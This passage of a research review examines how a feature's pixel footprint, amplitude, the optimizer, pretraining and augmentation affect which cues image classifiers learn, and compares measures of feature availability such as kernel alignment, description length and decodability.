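On test images where bird and background conflicted, networks classified the bird correctly more often when the bird was larger, when more squares were blank, or when the background had no colour. Adding noise to the background or removing its fine detail also helped. The changes also affected a pretrained ResNet-50, although the researchers trained only its final layer. Pretraining made networks rely more on the bird.

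These experiments show that a model's reliance on a feature depends on the image as well as the labels, but they do not isolate the effect of footprint. Enlarging the bird leaves less room for background but also shows more of the bird's detail. Blanking out squares of background is a cleaner test because it doesn't change the bird. However, a single remaining square may not show whether the background is water or land, in which case the background has become less predictive of the label as well as smaller.

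In the experiments in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), networks often learned a texture shortcut from degraded images as long as the texture still predicted the label. Keeping the texture visible but making it less predictive improved their decisions on images with conflicting cues more than degrading it did. A cue may therefore have to become very weak before its lower availability outweighs its predictivity.

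### Object size and feature type

In *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers*, Wolff and Wolff (2022) asked whether footprint could explain the preferences that other researchers had attributed to colour, texture or shape. They drew ten features (four coloured circles, three shapes and three textured patches). Each training class combined two features, such as a blue circle and a plus sign. They divided the 45 possible pairs into nine datasets of five classes, so that every feature appeared once in each dataset.

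The researchers trained a ResNet-18 on each dataset and tested it on all 45 pairs. Most pairs combined features from different classes, so the network had to follow one or the other. A feature's preference score was the share of its test images that the network assigned to its class. This score rose roughly linearly with the number of pixels in the feature. When they swapped the sizes of the largest and smallest features, the preferences reversed.

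They conclude that networks have no strong preference between colour, shape and texture once signal and noise are equal. The reversal is good evidence that size mattered more than feature type in these images. It is weaker evidence that the feature types are equivalent in general, because the features were separate objects that the network could recognize in several ways. A red circle, for example, differs from a plus sign in both colour and shape.

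Networks can also rely on some features more than others when the features share the same pixels. Scimeca and colleagues' networks relied more on colour than on the size, shape or orientation of the same object. *Teaching deep networks to see shape* likewise reports a bias towards colour and texture in images of simple shapes such as rectangles. A rectangle's colour and orientation occupy the same pixels, so pixel count cannot explain why a network would rely more on one of them.

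Wolff and Wolff also propose a general formula, in which preference equals signal minus noise. Signal is the pixel count, and noise covers variation within a feature, overlap between features, and loss of predictivity. The formula has no units or weights, so it does not determine how many pixels would compensate for a given loss of predictivity. It also mixes predictivity with availability by counting that loss as noise, and a measure of availability should keep the two separate.

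### Texture in the background

Wolff and Wolff tested a pretrained ResNet-50 on Geirhos and colleagues' conflict images, in which the texture covers the background as well as the object. They then replaced the background with white and shrank the object.

Shape bias is the share of shape decisions among all shape and texture decisions. It excludes images that the network assigned to any other class, so the last two columns give shape decisions and texture decisions as shares of all images.

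| Image | Shape bias | Decided by shape | Decided by texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.4% | 14% | 52% |
| White background | 66.3% | 44% | 22% |
| White background, object at 50% size | 87.7% | 50% | 7% |
| White background, object at 25% size | 89.1% | 38% | 5% |

Removing the background texture tripled the share of images that the network classified by shape. Shape bias was highest when the object was smallest, but the network classified fewer images by shape than it did at full size, because it recognized neither cue in more than half of the images. Wolff and Wolff explain the higher bias by arguing that texture depends on an object's area, while shape depends on the length of its outline. Halving an object's height and width halves its outline but leaves only a quarter of its area.

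In *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) faded the background texture in six steps. They adapted a test from research on children, in which a participant sees one object and chooses which of two others belongs with it. One option has the same shape as the first object and the other has the same texture. To test a network, they recorded its penultimate-layer activations for all three images and counted the option with activations closer to the first object's as the network's choice.

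Every network chose shape more often as the background faded. A ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet chose shape in 2% of trials with the full texture and in just over half with a white background. Several other networks reached 70% to 80%, and one trained without labels reached nearly 100%.

An untrained ResNet-50 also chose shape fairly often. This may be because two objects with the same outline in the same place overlap almost perfectly, which could be enough to make their activations similar. Tartaglini and colleagues therefore varied the size of the objects and moved them to random positions. The results became more varied, but all the networks still chose shape more often than chance, so overlap doesn't fully explain the preference.

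In these two texture studies, the researchers changed only the test images. A stronger cue can dominate the decision of any network that already uses both cues, even if the two were equally easy to learn. Only experiments that change the training images, such as those with circles and squares, show that a larger footprint makes a feature easier to learn.

### Noise and normalization

Amplitude is meaningful only relative to the rest of the input. In Hermann and colleagues' generator, that is just the other feature. Natural data also contain noise, which can mask a weak feature. Suppose a feature has an amplitude of 1 and a predictivity of 0.9, and we add independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 along its direction. The best classifier that uses only this feature then drops from 90% to about 82% accuracy. If the amplitude were 64, the classifier would lose almost no accuracy. In noisy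 data, a preference for the larger feature may therefore be justified, because the noise has made it the better predictor.

Preprocessing the input can remove differences in amplitude. If the two features occupied separate coordinates, dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation would put them on the same scale. Rescaling does much less when every coordinate contains a mixture dominated by the stronger feature, as in the generator. It also does not remove redundancy, since a feature that appears 100 times in the input still appears 100 times after rescaling.

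A more thorough method, whitening, rotates the data to uncorrelated directions and scales them to equal variance. Without noise, whitening would entirely remove the effect of the amplitude ratio and merge identical copies into one direction. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) uses partial whitening to make an image background harder to learn.

Ordinary image normalization subtracts one constant from each colour channel and divides the result by another, so a large background remains large relative to a small bird.

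### The optimizer

The α² in the learning-speed calculation comes from plain gradient descent. Adam, a widely used alternative, divides each weight's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, so a weight with small gradients can still change quickly. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) analyses two-layer networks on data where two dimensions carry information about the label. Gradient descent led to a straight boundary based on one dimension, while Adam led to a bent boundary based on both. Adam also gave higher accuracy on the worst combination of label and shortcut in several datasets, including Waterbirds and CelebA.

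However, Adam does not remove the effect of size. Hermann and colleagues used it in their experiments with circles and squares, and the larger shape still had an advantage.

A newer optimizer, Muon, changes the effect of amplitude more drastically. It treats the update to each layer as a table of numbers and adjusts it so that every independent direction in the table has the same size. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026), in *To Use or not to Use Muon*, compare a simplified version of Muon with gradient descent in a two-layer linear network. If s is the strength of a pattern in the data, the time to learn it is proportional to

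1/s for gradient descent, and √s for simplified Muon

For patterns with strengths of 4 and 1, gradient descent learns the stronger pattern in a quarter of the time it needs for the weaker one. Simplified Muon takes twice as long to learn the stronger pattern as the weaker one, because it increases the weights for both at the same speed and the stronger pattern requires larger weights.

The researchers then trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits, using either ordinary gradient descent or Muon. Each image also contained one bright pixel whose location indicated the digit. On test images where the pixel indicated a different digit from the handwriting, the network trained with gradient descent more often predicted the handwritten digit, while the one trained with Muon more often predicted the digit indicated by the pixel. Both networks were trained on the same images,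 so amplitude alone could not have predicted the difference.

The brightness of the pixel determined which optimizer did better. With a faint pixel, gradient descent reached a higher peak accuracy than Muon on digits without the pixel, because it mainly learned the stronger feature, the handwriting. With a bright pixel, the stronger feature was the pixel itself, so gradient descent learned that shortcut and Muon did better. *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026) finds that batch size also matters, since simplified Muon learns patterns in parallel when it uses all the data at each step but learns stronger patterns first when it uses small batches.

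### Position, redundancy and direction

The bright pixel also shows that a network does not always rely more on the feature with the larger footprint. The handwriting covers many pixels, yet the network trained with Muon relied more on the single bright pixel. One likely reason is that the bright pixel for a given digit is always in the same place, so a single weight can detect it. Handwriting varies in position and form, and its pixels are not copies of one another.

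An object's position can be a feature, but it has no pixels of its own. In an example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), every training image contains a star or a moon. Stars appear only in the top right and bottom left quarters, and moons only in the other two, so location predicts the label as well as shape does. The same pixels carry both features, so the pixel count does not indicate which one a network will use. A convolutional network that averaged its final activations over the image classified every test image correctly even with randomized positions, so it had learned the shapes.

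Footprint also gives redundant and informative pixels equal weight. Enlarging an area of plain blue sky only adds more pixels of the same colour, while enlarging a bird may reveal the shape of its beak.

Even a measure of amplitude that handled all these cases would miss the effect of a linear feature's direction in the input. In *Neural Anisotropy Directions* (2020), some convolutional networks did well only when the useful feature lay in certain directions, and a linear classifier outperformed them when it lay in others.

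### Strength in gradient starvation

Earlier work studied a feature's size, frequency and relation to the label together. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for cases where a frequent feature slows the learning of a rarer one. One experiment brightened all the pictures of dogs and darkened all the pictures of cats, and the trained network classified the animals by brightness alone. Brightness affected the whole picture and predicted every label, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of these two advantages.

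Pezeshki and colleagues gave a formal definition of strength in *Gradient Starvation* (2020). For each training example, they take the untrained network's list of gradients, ∇f(x), which also defines its tangent kernel. They multiply the list by the example's label, +1 or −1, and stack the lists in a table M. A standard decomposition then gives

M = U S Vᵀ

Each row of Vᵀ is a feature in their sense, and the corresponding number in S is its strength. The columns of U record how much of each feature an example contains and whether that feature supports the example's label. For a simple case with two coupled features, they prove that strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

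The formula includes the labels, but relabeling the same inputs would not change any strength, because multiplying rows by +1 or −1 does not change the numbers in S. The relation to the labels is in U, so the labels' presence in the formula does not support Hermann and colleagues' objection that strength mixes predictivity with availability.

However, changing a feature's predictivity usually changes the inputs too. In Hermann and colleagues' generator, a single feature with an amplitude of 1 and a predictivity of 0.5 has an average squared value of 1. At a predictivity of 0.9, the two classes lie further apart, and the average squared value is 1 + 1.28², or about 2.64. In a linear network, the feature's strength would therefore rise by a factor of about 1.6, even though its amplitude had not changed.

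Researchers also cannot choose which features the decomposition returns. Its patterns are perpendicular to one another, and a correlated bird and background may both contribute to the same pattern. The background then has no separate strength to compare with the bird's.

Strength also does not fully describe one of the paper's own examples. Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network on two classes of points that a curved boundary could separate. When they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used mainly the horizontal position and ignored the vertical. Neither Adam nor batch normalization, which rescales activations inside the network, changed this. The shift hardly affected the size of either feature, but it let one of them account for all the labels.

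### Measuring a feature that nobody planted

In all the experiments with artificial data, the researchers chose the amplitude or footprint themselves. Hermann and colleagues altered natural images but did not measure whether the original backgrounds had a larger amplitude than the birds. To predict how much a model will rely on a feature in an ordinary dataset, a researcher would need to make that kind of measurement before training.

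A researcher could measure the pixel footprint of an object or background by outlining it in each image and counting the pixels inside the outline. This works for Waterbirds, which comes with outlines of the birds, but not for a smile or a drawing style, whose boundaries are unclear.

A more general option is to label every image with the values of all the features of interest, then regress each pixel on those values. Each feature then has one coefficient per pixel, and the square root of the sum of the squared coefficients estimates its amplitude. In Hermann and colleagues' vector data, this procedure would recover α_s and α_c exactly, even though the features are correlated.

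This estimate would work less well for objects that move around. Suppose a feature changes the colour of a 2,000-pixel circle by one unit. If the circle is always in the same place, the estimated amplitude is √2,000, or about 45. If it can appear anywhere in a 224 × 224 image, each pixel belongs to the circle in only about 4% of images, and the estimate falls to about 9. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so the moving circle may be nearly as available to it as the fixed one. If the feature is the difference between two types of bird shown in many poses, its average effect on any one pixel could be close to zero.

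Editing individual images avoids this averaging. A researcher could change the circle's colour in each image and measure how much the pixel values change, which gives 45 wherever the circle is. The equivalent edit in Waterbirds would replace an ocean with a forest. But two photographs of oceans also differ in most of their pixels, so the researcher would have to compare this change with the change from replacing one ocean with another.

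*Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* suggests another candidate, the largest eigenvalue of the feature's covariance, which is the variance along the feature's most variable direction. In the paper's analysis of linear regression, the upper bound on a model's reliance on a spurious feature rises with this eigenvalue. A background whose pixels brighten and darken together would have a large value. The researcher must already know which pixels belong to the feature, and actual reliance need not rise with the bound.

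Pixel distances also don't reflect what the network can detect, as the experiments on direction show. For natural datasets, Lim and colleagues instead propose kernel alignment, which takes the network into account and rises with the size of a planted patch. It therefore lacks the main advantage of amplitude, which describes the input without reference to any network.

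## Cases in which the measures rank features differently

Measures that depend on different properties, such as amplitude and kernel alignment, can rank the same two features in opposite orders. A dataset of eight points is small enough to calculate several of these measures exactly.

### Eight points and two features

Let s, u and v each be +1 or −1, which gives eight combinations. The input for each combination is

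x = (a s, u, v)

where a is a positive number that sets the amplitude of s. One feature is s itself. The other is t = uv, which is +1 when u and v agree and −1 when they differ, so it is an XOR. Each feature is positive on four of the eight points, and neither carries information about the other.

A linear probe on the input recovers s perfectly at any value of a, as long as large weights are not penalized. If a shrinks by a factor of ten, the probe needs a weight ten times as large. The product of t and any of the three inputs averages zero over the eight points, so the loss is lowest when every weight is zero. The probe then gives both values of t a probability of 50%. A hand-picked threshold that predicts +1 only when u + v is above 1 would be right on six of the eight points, but minimizing squared error or cross-entropy does not produce this threshold.

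A penalty on the weights makes the probe sensitive to a. If the probe minimizes the average squared error plus 0.1 times the sum of the squared weights, its R² for s is 0.99 when a is 1 and 0.17 when a is 0.1. The probe's accuracy stays at 100% because its predictions keep the right sign.

The rule for s is shorter than the rule for t whatever a is. A program for s returns the sign of the first number, while a program for t has to multiply the second and third. Lempel-Ziv complexity, the computable substitute for program length, does not always rank s as simpler. When the inputs are listed in numerical order, it is 9 for s and 12 for t if s is the first or last bit, but 12 for both if s is the middle bit. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026), in *Cognitive Thermometers*, warn of the same problem in measuring the complexity of word meanings, where the way the meanings are written as strings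 can change how they rank.

For a linear network, the tangent kernel is proportional to the dot product of two inputs:

K(x, x′) = a²ss′ + uu′ + vv′

Multiplying this table by the list of s values returns the same list times 8a², so s is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 8a². In the same way, u and v have eigenvalue 8, and t has eigenvalue 0. The size of the kernel is ‖K‖ = 8√(a⁴ + 2). When a feature is an eigenvector, its alignment is its eigenvalue divided by ‖K‖, so

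alignment of s = a²/√(a⁴ + 2)

This is 0.58 when a is 1 and 0.007 when a is 0.1. The alignment of t is always 0. Although 0.007 is close to 0, a linear network will learn s if it trains for long enough, but it will never learn t.

Now consider the kernel (1 + x·x′)². Up to a constant factor, this is the tangent kernel of a very wide network with one hidden layer of units that square their inputs, if only that layer's weights change. Expanding the square gives

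(a⁴ + 3) + 2a²ss′ + 2uu′ + 2vv′ + 2a²(su)(s′u′) + 2a²(sv)(s′v′) + 2(uv)(u′v′)

Each eigenvalue is eight times the corresponding coefficient, so the eigenvalues are 16a² for s and 16 for t. They are equal when a is 1. When a is 0.1, the error in t shrinks 100 times as fast as the error in s.

The reversal also occurs with ordinary ReLU units. In a very wide two-layer ReLU network without bias terms, the standard formula for the tangent kernel gives s an eigenvalue 2.1 times that of t when a is 1. When a is 0.1, the eigenvalue of t is 66 times that of s. The two eigenvalues are equal when a is about 0.72.

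Even the amplitudes of s and t depend on how we measure amplitude. Regressing each input coordinate on the two features gives s an amplitude of a and t an amplitude of 0, since t has no average effect on any coordinate. If we instead measure amplitude by editing individual inputs, flipping s moves the input by a distance of 2a, while flipping t, by reversing either u or v, moves it by 2.

| Measure | More available when a = 1 | More available when a = 0.1 |
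|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of an unpenalized linear probe | s (100% against 50%) | s (100% against 50%) |
| Length of the rule | s | s |
| Alignment with the linear kernel | s (0.58 against 0) | s (0.007 against 0) |
| Amplitude by regression | s (1 against 0) | s (0.1 against 0) |
| Distance moved by flipping the feature | tie (2 each) | t (2 against 0.2) |
| Alignment with the kernel (1 + x·x′)² | tie (0.32 each) | t (0.44 against 0.004) |
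| Eigenvalue in a wide ReLU network | s (2.1 to 1) | t (66 to 1) |

All of these rankings are calculated correctly. A linear network can use only s, so the first and third rows describe it correctly. When a is small, a wide nonlinear network trained briefly will learn t and hardly begin to learn s, even though t has the longer rule and a linear probe cannot read it from the input. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance would set a to 1 and remove the reversal, so the ranking can also depend on a routine preprocessing step.

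### Images with shuffled pixels

The eight-point example changed the scale of the input and kept the rule, whereas shuffling an image's pixels changes the rule and keeps the scale. Suppose we apply the same random rearrangement of pixels to every image in a dataset. Each image keeps all its pixel values, so each feature keeps its pixel footprint and amplitude, and a linear probe on the raw pixels does as well as before.

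Shuffling the pixels of every image in the same way makes the rule for recognizing a shape much longer, because a program has to put the pixels back in order before it can look for edges. Specifying one arrangement of the 1,024 pixels in a 32 × 32 image takes about 8,770 bits. A rule based on the image's average colour stays the same, because the average doesn't depend on the order of the pixels, and a rule about one particular pixel only needs a new position.

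The shuffle does not affect a fully connected network as it does a convolutional one. Shuffling the pixels is equivalent to shuffling the first layer's weights, and since the random starting weights are equally likely to come in any order, training proceeds in the same way.

Ivan (2019), in *Convolutional Neural Networks on Randomized Data*, trained a convolutional network and a fully connected network on three sets of small images. The fully connected network consisted of the last layers of the convolutional one.

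| Images | Convolutional, natural | Convolutional, shuffled | Fully connected, natural | Fully connected, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 99.5% | 98.2% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| Clothing | 94.3% | 89.6% | 91.0% | 90.9% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 88.9% | 57.3% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

On shuffled images, the convolutional network did worse than the fully connected one in all three datasets. Ivan partly restored its accuracy on the shuffled photographs, to 62%, by replacing its convolutional layers with two whose filters sample pixels spaced four apart. Training on a single colour channel reduced the convolutional network's accuracy by about 2% on natural images and by much more on shuffled ones. This suggests that the network relied more on colour, which shuffling preserves, once local shapes were gone.

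*Position* (2025), a paper on measures of generalization, reports that a ResNet-50 trained on handwritten digits had a test error of 2.2% on unshuffled images, 6.0% when all the images were shuffled in the same way, and 46% when each was shuffled differently. A shared shuffle therefore makes the digits only somewhat harder for a convolutional network to recognize, while separate shuffles destroy the information about where the ink was.

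Rule length predicts the convolutional network's difficulty but wrongly implies that the fully connected network should have trouble too. Amplitude and footprint correctly imply that the fully connected network should have no trouble, but wrongly imply the same for the convolutional network. If we defined rule length on a reference machine that does not encode which pixels are neighbours, the shuffle would not lengthen the rule, but rule length would then no longer account for the convolutional network's difficulty. Measures taken on the network itself, such as kernel alignment, learning time or description length with the whole network as the probe, can take a different value for each architecture.

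### The same features after pretraining

Pretraining changes the network but not the images or the rules, so it can change a feature's decodability but not its footprint or rule length. Hermann and Lampinen found that training tends to make relevant features easier to decode and irrelevant ones harder. A network pretrained on texture and one pretrained on shape therefore start a later task with different availability for the same two features.

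The ranking reversed in experiments by Tartaglini and colleagues. On the original conflict images, an untrained ResNet-50 and one trained on images without labels both slightly favoured shape, while one trained on ImageNet labels almost always chose texture. All three were tested on the same images, so neither footprint nor the rule for shape can explain the difference.

Architecture can also affect which feature is more decodable, even when the pretraining data are the same. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, fitted linear probes to two frozen networks trained on ImageNet, using conflict images with 16 shape classes and 16 texture classes. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, probe accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture. In ResNet-50, just before the final averaging step, it was 66.2% for shape and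 80.9% for texture. Chance was 6.25%. Both networks mostly classified the images by texture, even though shape was more decodable in AlexNet's convolutional layers.

### Shape and texture

These results bear on an apparent contradiction between two findings. Hermann and Lampinen found that shape was easier to decode than texture from untrained networks, and that networks trained on both favoured shape, but Geirhos and colleagues found that standard ImageNet networks favour texture. The contradiction has at least three possible explanations: the area the texture covers in the test images, differences between the datasets, and how researchers alter the images during training.

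Footprint clearly affects the test, since Wolff and Wolff's ResNet-50 switched from favouring texture to favouring shape once they masked out the background texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) finds that this kind of masking raises the measured shape bias of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylized images, which is meant to make networks use shape.

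But footprint does not fully explain the preference for texture. When Geirhos and colleagues filled plain silhouettes with texture, leaving none in the background, the networks still favoured texture. Wolff and Wolff reply that a silhouette omits the shapes inside an object, such as an eye or a wheel, and so understates the shape cue. That is plausible, but it does not apply to Tartaglini and colleagues' comparison, in which training reversed the preference on the same images.

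The conflict images have other faults. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in them. Agreement between participants was 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. ImageNet-trained convolutional networks, choosing among all their labels, identified the shape in 4% of the images and the texture in 21%. The usual shape bias score doesn't reflect such low accuracy because it is a ratio, so a network that identifies 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same score as one that identifies 80% and 20%.

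Kim and colleagues then made separate images of shapes and textures that people could recognize reliably. Average accuracy rose to 46% for shape and 63% for texture. This difference could come from the object classes, because they used classes with distinctive outlines for shape and different classes with distinctive surfaces for texture.

Differences between the datasets explain more of the disagreement. In Hermann and Lampinen's images, the textures were small artificial patterns, and each shape appeared whole. ImageNet contains many dog breeds with similar outlines, and Hermann, Chen and Kornblith suggest that a network needs texture to tell them apart. If so, part of the preference for texture reflects its predictivity in ImageNet, and a measure of availability should not capture predictivity.

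They also tested how easily networks learn each cue in isolation by training AlexNet and ResNet-50 from random weights on images with conflicting cues, using either the shape or the texture as the label. On large letters built from small letters, both networks learned the shape at least as accurately as the texture, and AlexNet needed less data and fewer epochs to learn the shape. Shape is therefore both faster to learn and more decodable from untrained networks on synthetic images, so the contradiction is more between synthetic images and ImageNet than between the two measures.

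The third explanation is augmentation, which means randomly altering training images. Standard ImageNet training crops each image to a random rectangle that can cover as little as 8% of it. Such a crop often cuts off an object's outline but keeps its texture. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith found that a ResNet-50 trained on central crops had a shape bias of 28.4%, compared with 19.5% for random crops. They then added other alterations one at a time, so each row of the table includes the changes in the rows above it. The middle columns show how often the network chose the correct shape or texture class.

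| Training | Shape bias | Chose shape | Chose texture | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard random crops | 19.5% | 11.7% | 48.4% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion, blur and noise | 36.1% | 20.1% | 35.5% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the image | 48.7% | 29.1% | 30.7% | 73.5% |
| More frequent alterations | 55.2% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 72.0% |
| Three times as many epochs | 62.2% | 38.3% | 23.3% | 71.1% |

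This is the best evidence that training produces much of the preference, because the architecture and test images stayed the same. It also shows that cropping is only part of the cause, since the network trained on central crops still favoured texture. The loss of accuracy on ImageNet fits the suggestion that texture is useful there. Hermann and Lampinen did not crop their images, so cropping could not have removed the outline.

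Augmentation and footprint each change the score by more than 40 percentage points, but augmentation acts during training and footprint acts during the test. ImageNet's content and the augmentation help to explain why trained networks came to favour texture, while the background texture helps to explain why the conflict test gave such a low score for shape. Neither result shows that untrained decodability ranked Hermann and Lampinen's own features wrongly, because "shape" and "texture" refer to different features in the two kinds of image.

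Researchers also disagree about whether ImageNet networks rely on texture for ordinary photographs. Burgert and colleagues concluded that they rely mainly on local shape, because scrambling small patches hurt accuracy more than smoothing away texture did. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, object that the scrambling may simply have destroyed more information about the object's category. They measure this damage with an index:

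damage = 1 − J(altered images) / J(original images)

Here J is the variation between categories divided by the variation within them, calculated from hand-designed image statistics instead of a network. Blurring the images removed texture, and warping them disrupted shape. At similar levels of damage, all five convolutional networks tested lost more accuracy from blurring than from warping, which suggests that they rely more on texture than on shape.

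Matching the damage is an improvement, but the index has weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues fitted it, using up to 512 dimensions, to the same 800 original images on which they calculated J. A fit this flexible can make the original categories look more separate than they are, so some of the measured damage may only reflect departure from the fitted images. Blurring also weakens outlines. In Burgert and colleagues' measurements, it reduced one index of edge structure to 58% of its original value, compared with 86% for the edge-preserving filter they used to suppress texture in their main experiment. Some of the accuracy lost to blurring may therefore come from damaged shape, and the dispute remains open.

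### Do the measures agree on ordinary features?

These cases could all be exceptions to a general pattern of agreement. Paren expects measures of simplicity, which all reflect the information needed to describe a function, to be highly correlated in practice. Paren considers seven measures, including decodability before training, the number of pieces in a decision boundary, Kolmogorov complexity and usable information, but does not test whether they agree. Several other studies provide partial evidence on this question.

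*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 thesis, compares learning speed with rule length by training a network on each of the 256 ways of assigning four objects to four codes. The network learned fastest when all four objects had the same code. Across the assignments, learning speed had a correlation of more than 0.65 with the number of bits needed to write down the assignment.

*Neural Networks Track the Logical Complexity of Boolean Concepts* (Carcassi and Szymanik, 2022) also found that logical complexity and the effort a network needs to learn a category give similar rankings. How closely the rankings agreed depended on which logical operators the formulas could use. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik explain that formulas of at most eight symbols can express all 65,536 functions of four bits when nine operators are available, but some functions need 35 symbols when only "or" and "not"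 are available. Two researchers who both measure rule length can therefore get different results if they allow different operators.

Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik bring together learning speed, logical formula length and Lempel-Ziv complexity as measures for quantifiers, which are expressions such as "some", "most" and "at least four". Most quantifiers in natural languages are monotone, meaning that a true sentence stays true when a phrase in it becomes more general or more specific, depending on the quantifier. For example, if most people in a city like to hike, most of them like to go outdoors. Networks learned "at least 4" faster than the non-monotone "at least 6 or at most 2". Monotone quantifiers also tend to have shorter logical formulas and lower Lempel-Ziv complexity, so all three measures agree on this property.

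Ease of learning and complexity are related, but one cannot replace the other. They agree less well on other properties that quantifiers share across languages. Quantifiers with those properties were often more complex by the Lempel-Ziv measure, although networks learned them more easily. Ease of learning was also a much better predictor than formula length of how monotone a quantifier is, and adding formula length improved the prediction very little.

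Fel and colleagues come closest to a test on natural images, with a correlation of nearly 0.5 between depth of computation and learning time for 10,000 features. A correlation of this size leaves many disagreements about individual pairs. If two measures follow bell curves and have a correlation of r, the share of pairs that they rank in the same order is

½ + arcsin(r)/π

Two measures would rank 67% of feature pairs in the same order if their correlation were 0.5, 73% if it were 0.65 and 86% if it were 0.9. Even highly correlated measures would rank about one pair in seven differently. Most of these pairs would be features with similar availability. Nearly all measures would give the same ranking for features that differ greatly in availability, such as the colour of a large patch and the parity of many scattered pixels, and Paren's expectation is most reasonable for such pairs.

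Paren's argument also covers fewer measures than it may seem to, since the list omits amplitude, footprint and kernel alignment. The amount of information needed to describe a function stays the same when a researcher rescales the function's input, pretrains the network or crops the training images. These are ordinary steps in machine learning, so the measures can disagree even without carefully constructed functions. The measures might correlate strongly across features for one network and dataset but respond differently when either changes.

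No published study appears to have computed decodability before training, description length, kernel alignment, depth of computation and amplitude for the same set of features. Existing comparisons cover two or three measures at a time, mostly on small logical functions. Hermann and Lampinen's images would suit a fuller test, because researchers can vary the size of each shape and train networks on its colour, shape or texture separately. Without such a test, the claim that the measures largely agree is a reasonable guess for features that differ greatly in difficulty, but unsupported for features of similar difficulty.

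## How well the measures forecast what a trained network uses

When two measures rank a pair of features differently, a researcher can find out which measure is right by training a network on the pair and testing which feature its decisions depend on. Few studies do exactly this. Many others are only partly relevant because they take the measure too late or look at a different outcome.

### What a fair test needs

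A fair test avoids the circularity problem by measuring the features before the network trains on the task, or in a separate training run for each feature.

The two features must also compete for the same label. *Predicting Fine-Tuning Performance with Probing* (Zhu, Shahtalebi and Rudzicz, 2022) tested forecasts without this competition. The researchers fitted probes for seven grammatical properties to 25 language models and used the probes' accuracies to predict how well each model would do on six tasks after fine-tuning. Predictions from only three probe results had 42% to 81% less error than predictions from random numbers. But a model can reach the same accuracy by using a shortcut or the core feature, so these forecasts do not show which one it relies on. The improvement is probably also overstated, because the researchers had 84 probe results per model and searched the approximately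 95,000 possible combinations of three for the best one. Twenty of the 25 models were copies of four others, and the researchers had damaged these copies by training them on scrambled text.

A forecast of which feature a network will use must either compare equally predictive features or account for the difference in predictivity. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* reports an experiment in which linear classifiers learned to recognize textured digits from ten frozen representations, including raw pixels and two random networks. The more reliably the texture predicted the digit in training, the more often the classifiers followed the texture when the two conflicted. When the texture had always matched the digit in training, they chose the class indicated by the texture on 97.5% of conflict images and the correct digit on 0.5%. The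 representations were the same throughout, so a change in decodability could not have caused the shift.

The researcher also has to measure reliance directly, with a conflict or suppression test. To compare rival measures fairly, the researcher has to test them on the same pairs, including pairs of similar difficulty, where the measures are most likely to disagree.

### The supporting studies

| Study | Measure | Model | Feature pairs | Outcome | Strength of association |
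|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermann and Lampinen | Decodability before training | AlexNet, ResNet-50, plain network | 3 | Decodability after training (2 pairs), reliance (1 pair) | Correct for all 3 |
| Mehri and Schütze | Decodability before fine-tuning | 11 language models | None (70 single relations) | Accuracy on new subjects | Correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 |
| Lim and colleagues | Kernel alignment during training | ResNet-18 | 1, with and without pretraining | Agreement with each label on test images | Correct both times |
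| Murali and colleagues | Prediction depth | ResNet-18 | 6 | Accuracy with the core feature alone | Clear for 5, unstable for 1 |
| Lovering and colleagues | Ratio of description lengths | 4 pretrained language models, LSTM | 20 | Evidence needed against the shortcut | Rank correlation of −0.50 to −0.82 |
| Cruz and colleagues | Ratio of description lengths | GPT-2 | 10 | Reward when only one feature is present | Rose with the ratio |
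| Marty and colleagues | Description length and predictivity | Digit classifiers | 3 features | Order of switching as data grew | As predicted |
| Scimeca and colleagues | Smallest network that learns the feature | ResNet20 | 6 (from 4 features) | Choice in conflict tests | Same order |
| Shah and colleagues | Number of linear pieces | Mainly plain networks | 3 combinations | Accuracy after shuffling a feature | Correct for all 3 |
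| Fel and colleagues | Depth of computation, after training | ResNet-50 | None (10,000 features) | Contribution to class scores | Complex features contributed less |
| Hermann and colleagues | Pixel footprint | ResNet-18 | 1, at several sizes | Shortcut bias | Grew with size |
| Wolff and Wolff | Pixel footprint | ResNet-18 | 45 (from 10 features) | Choice in conflict tests | Roughly linear |

Lovering and colleagues come closest to a fair test. They measured each feature with the other held constant, made the two compete, and varied the shortcut's predictivity. But they compared description length only with closely related measures. Even their strongest result, a correlation of −0.82 for BERT, is compatible with a true value between about −0.93 and −0.59, a range too wide to show which of two good measures is better.

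Mehri and Schütze compared decodability with another measure, recall, but their test had no competing features. Their result was stable across three runs of one model, each with new random names and a new fine-tuning seed. The correlations were 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92.

None of these studies tests two kinds of measure, such as description length and pixel footprint, on the same competing features. The table therefore provides much stronger evidence that availability affects reliance than it does for any particular measure of availability.

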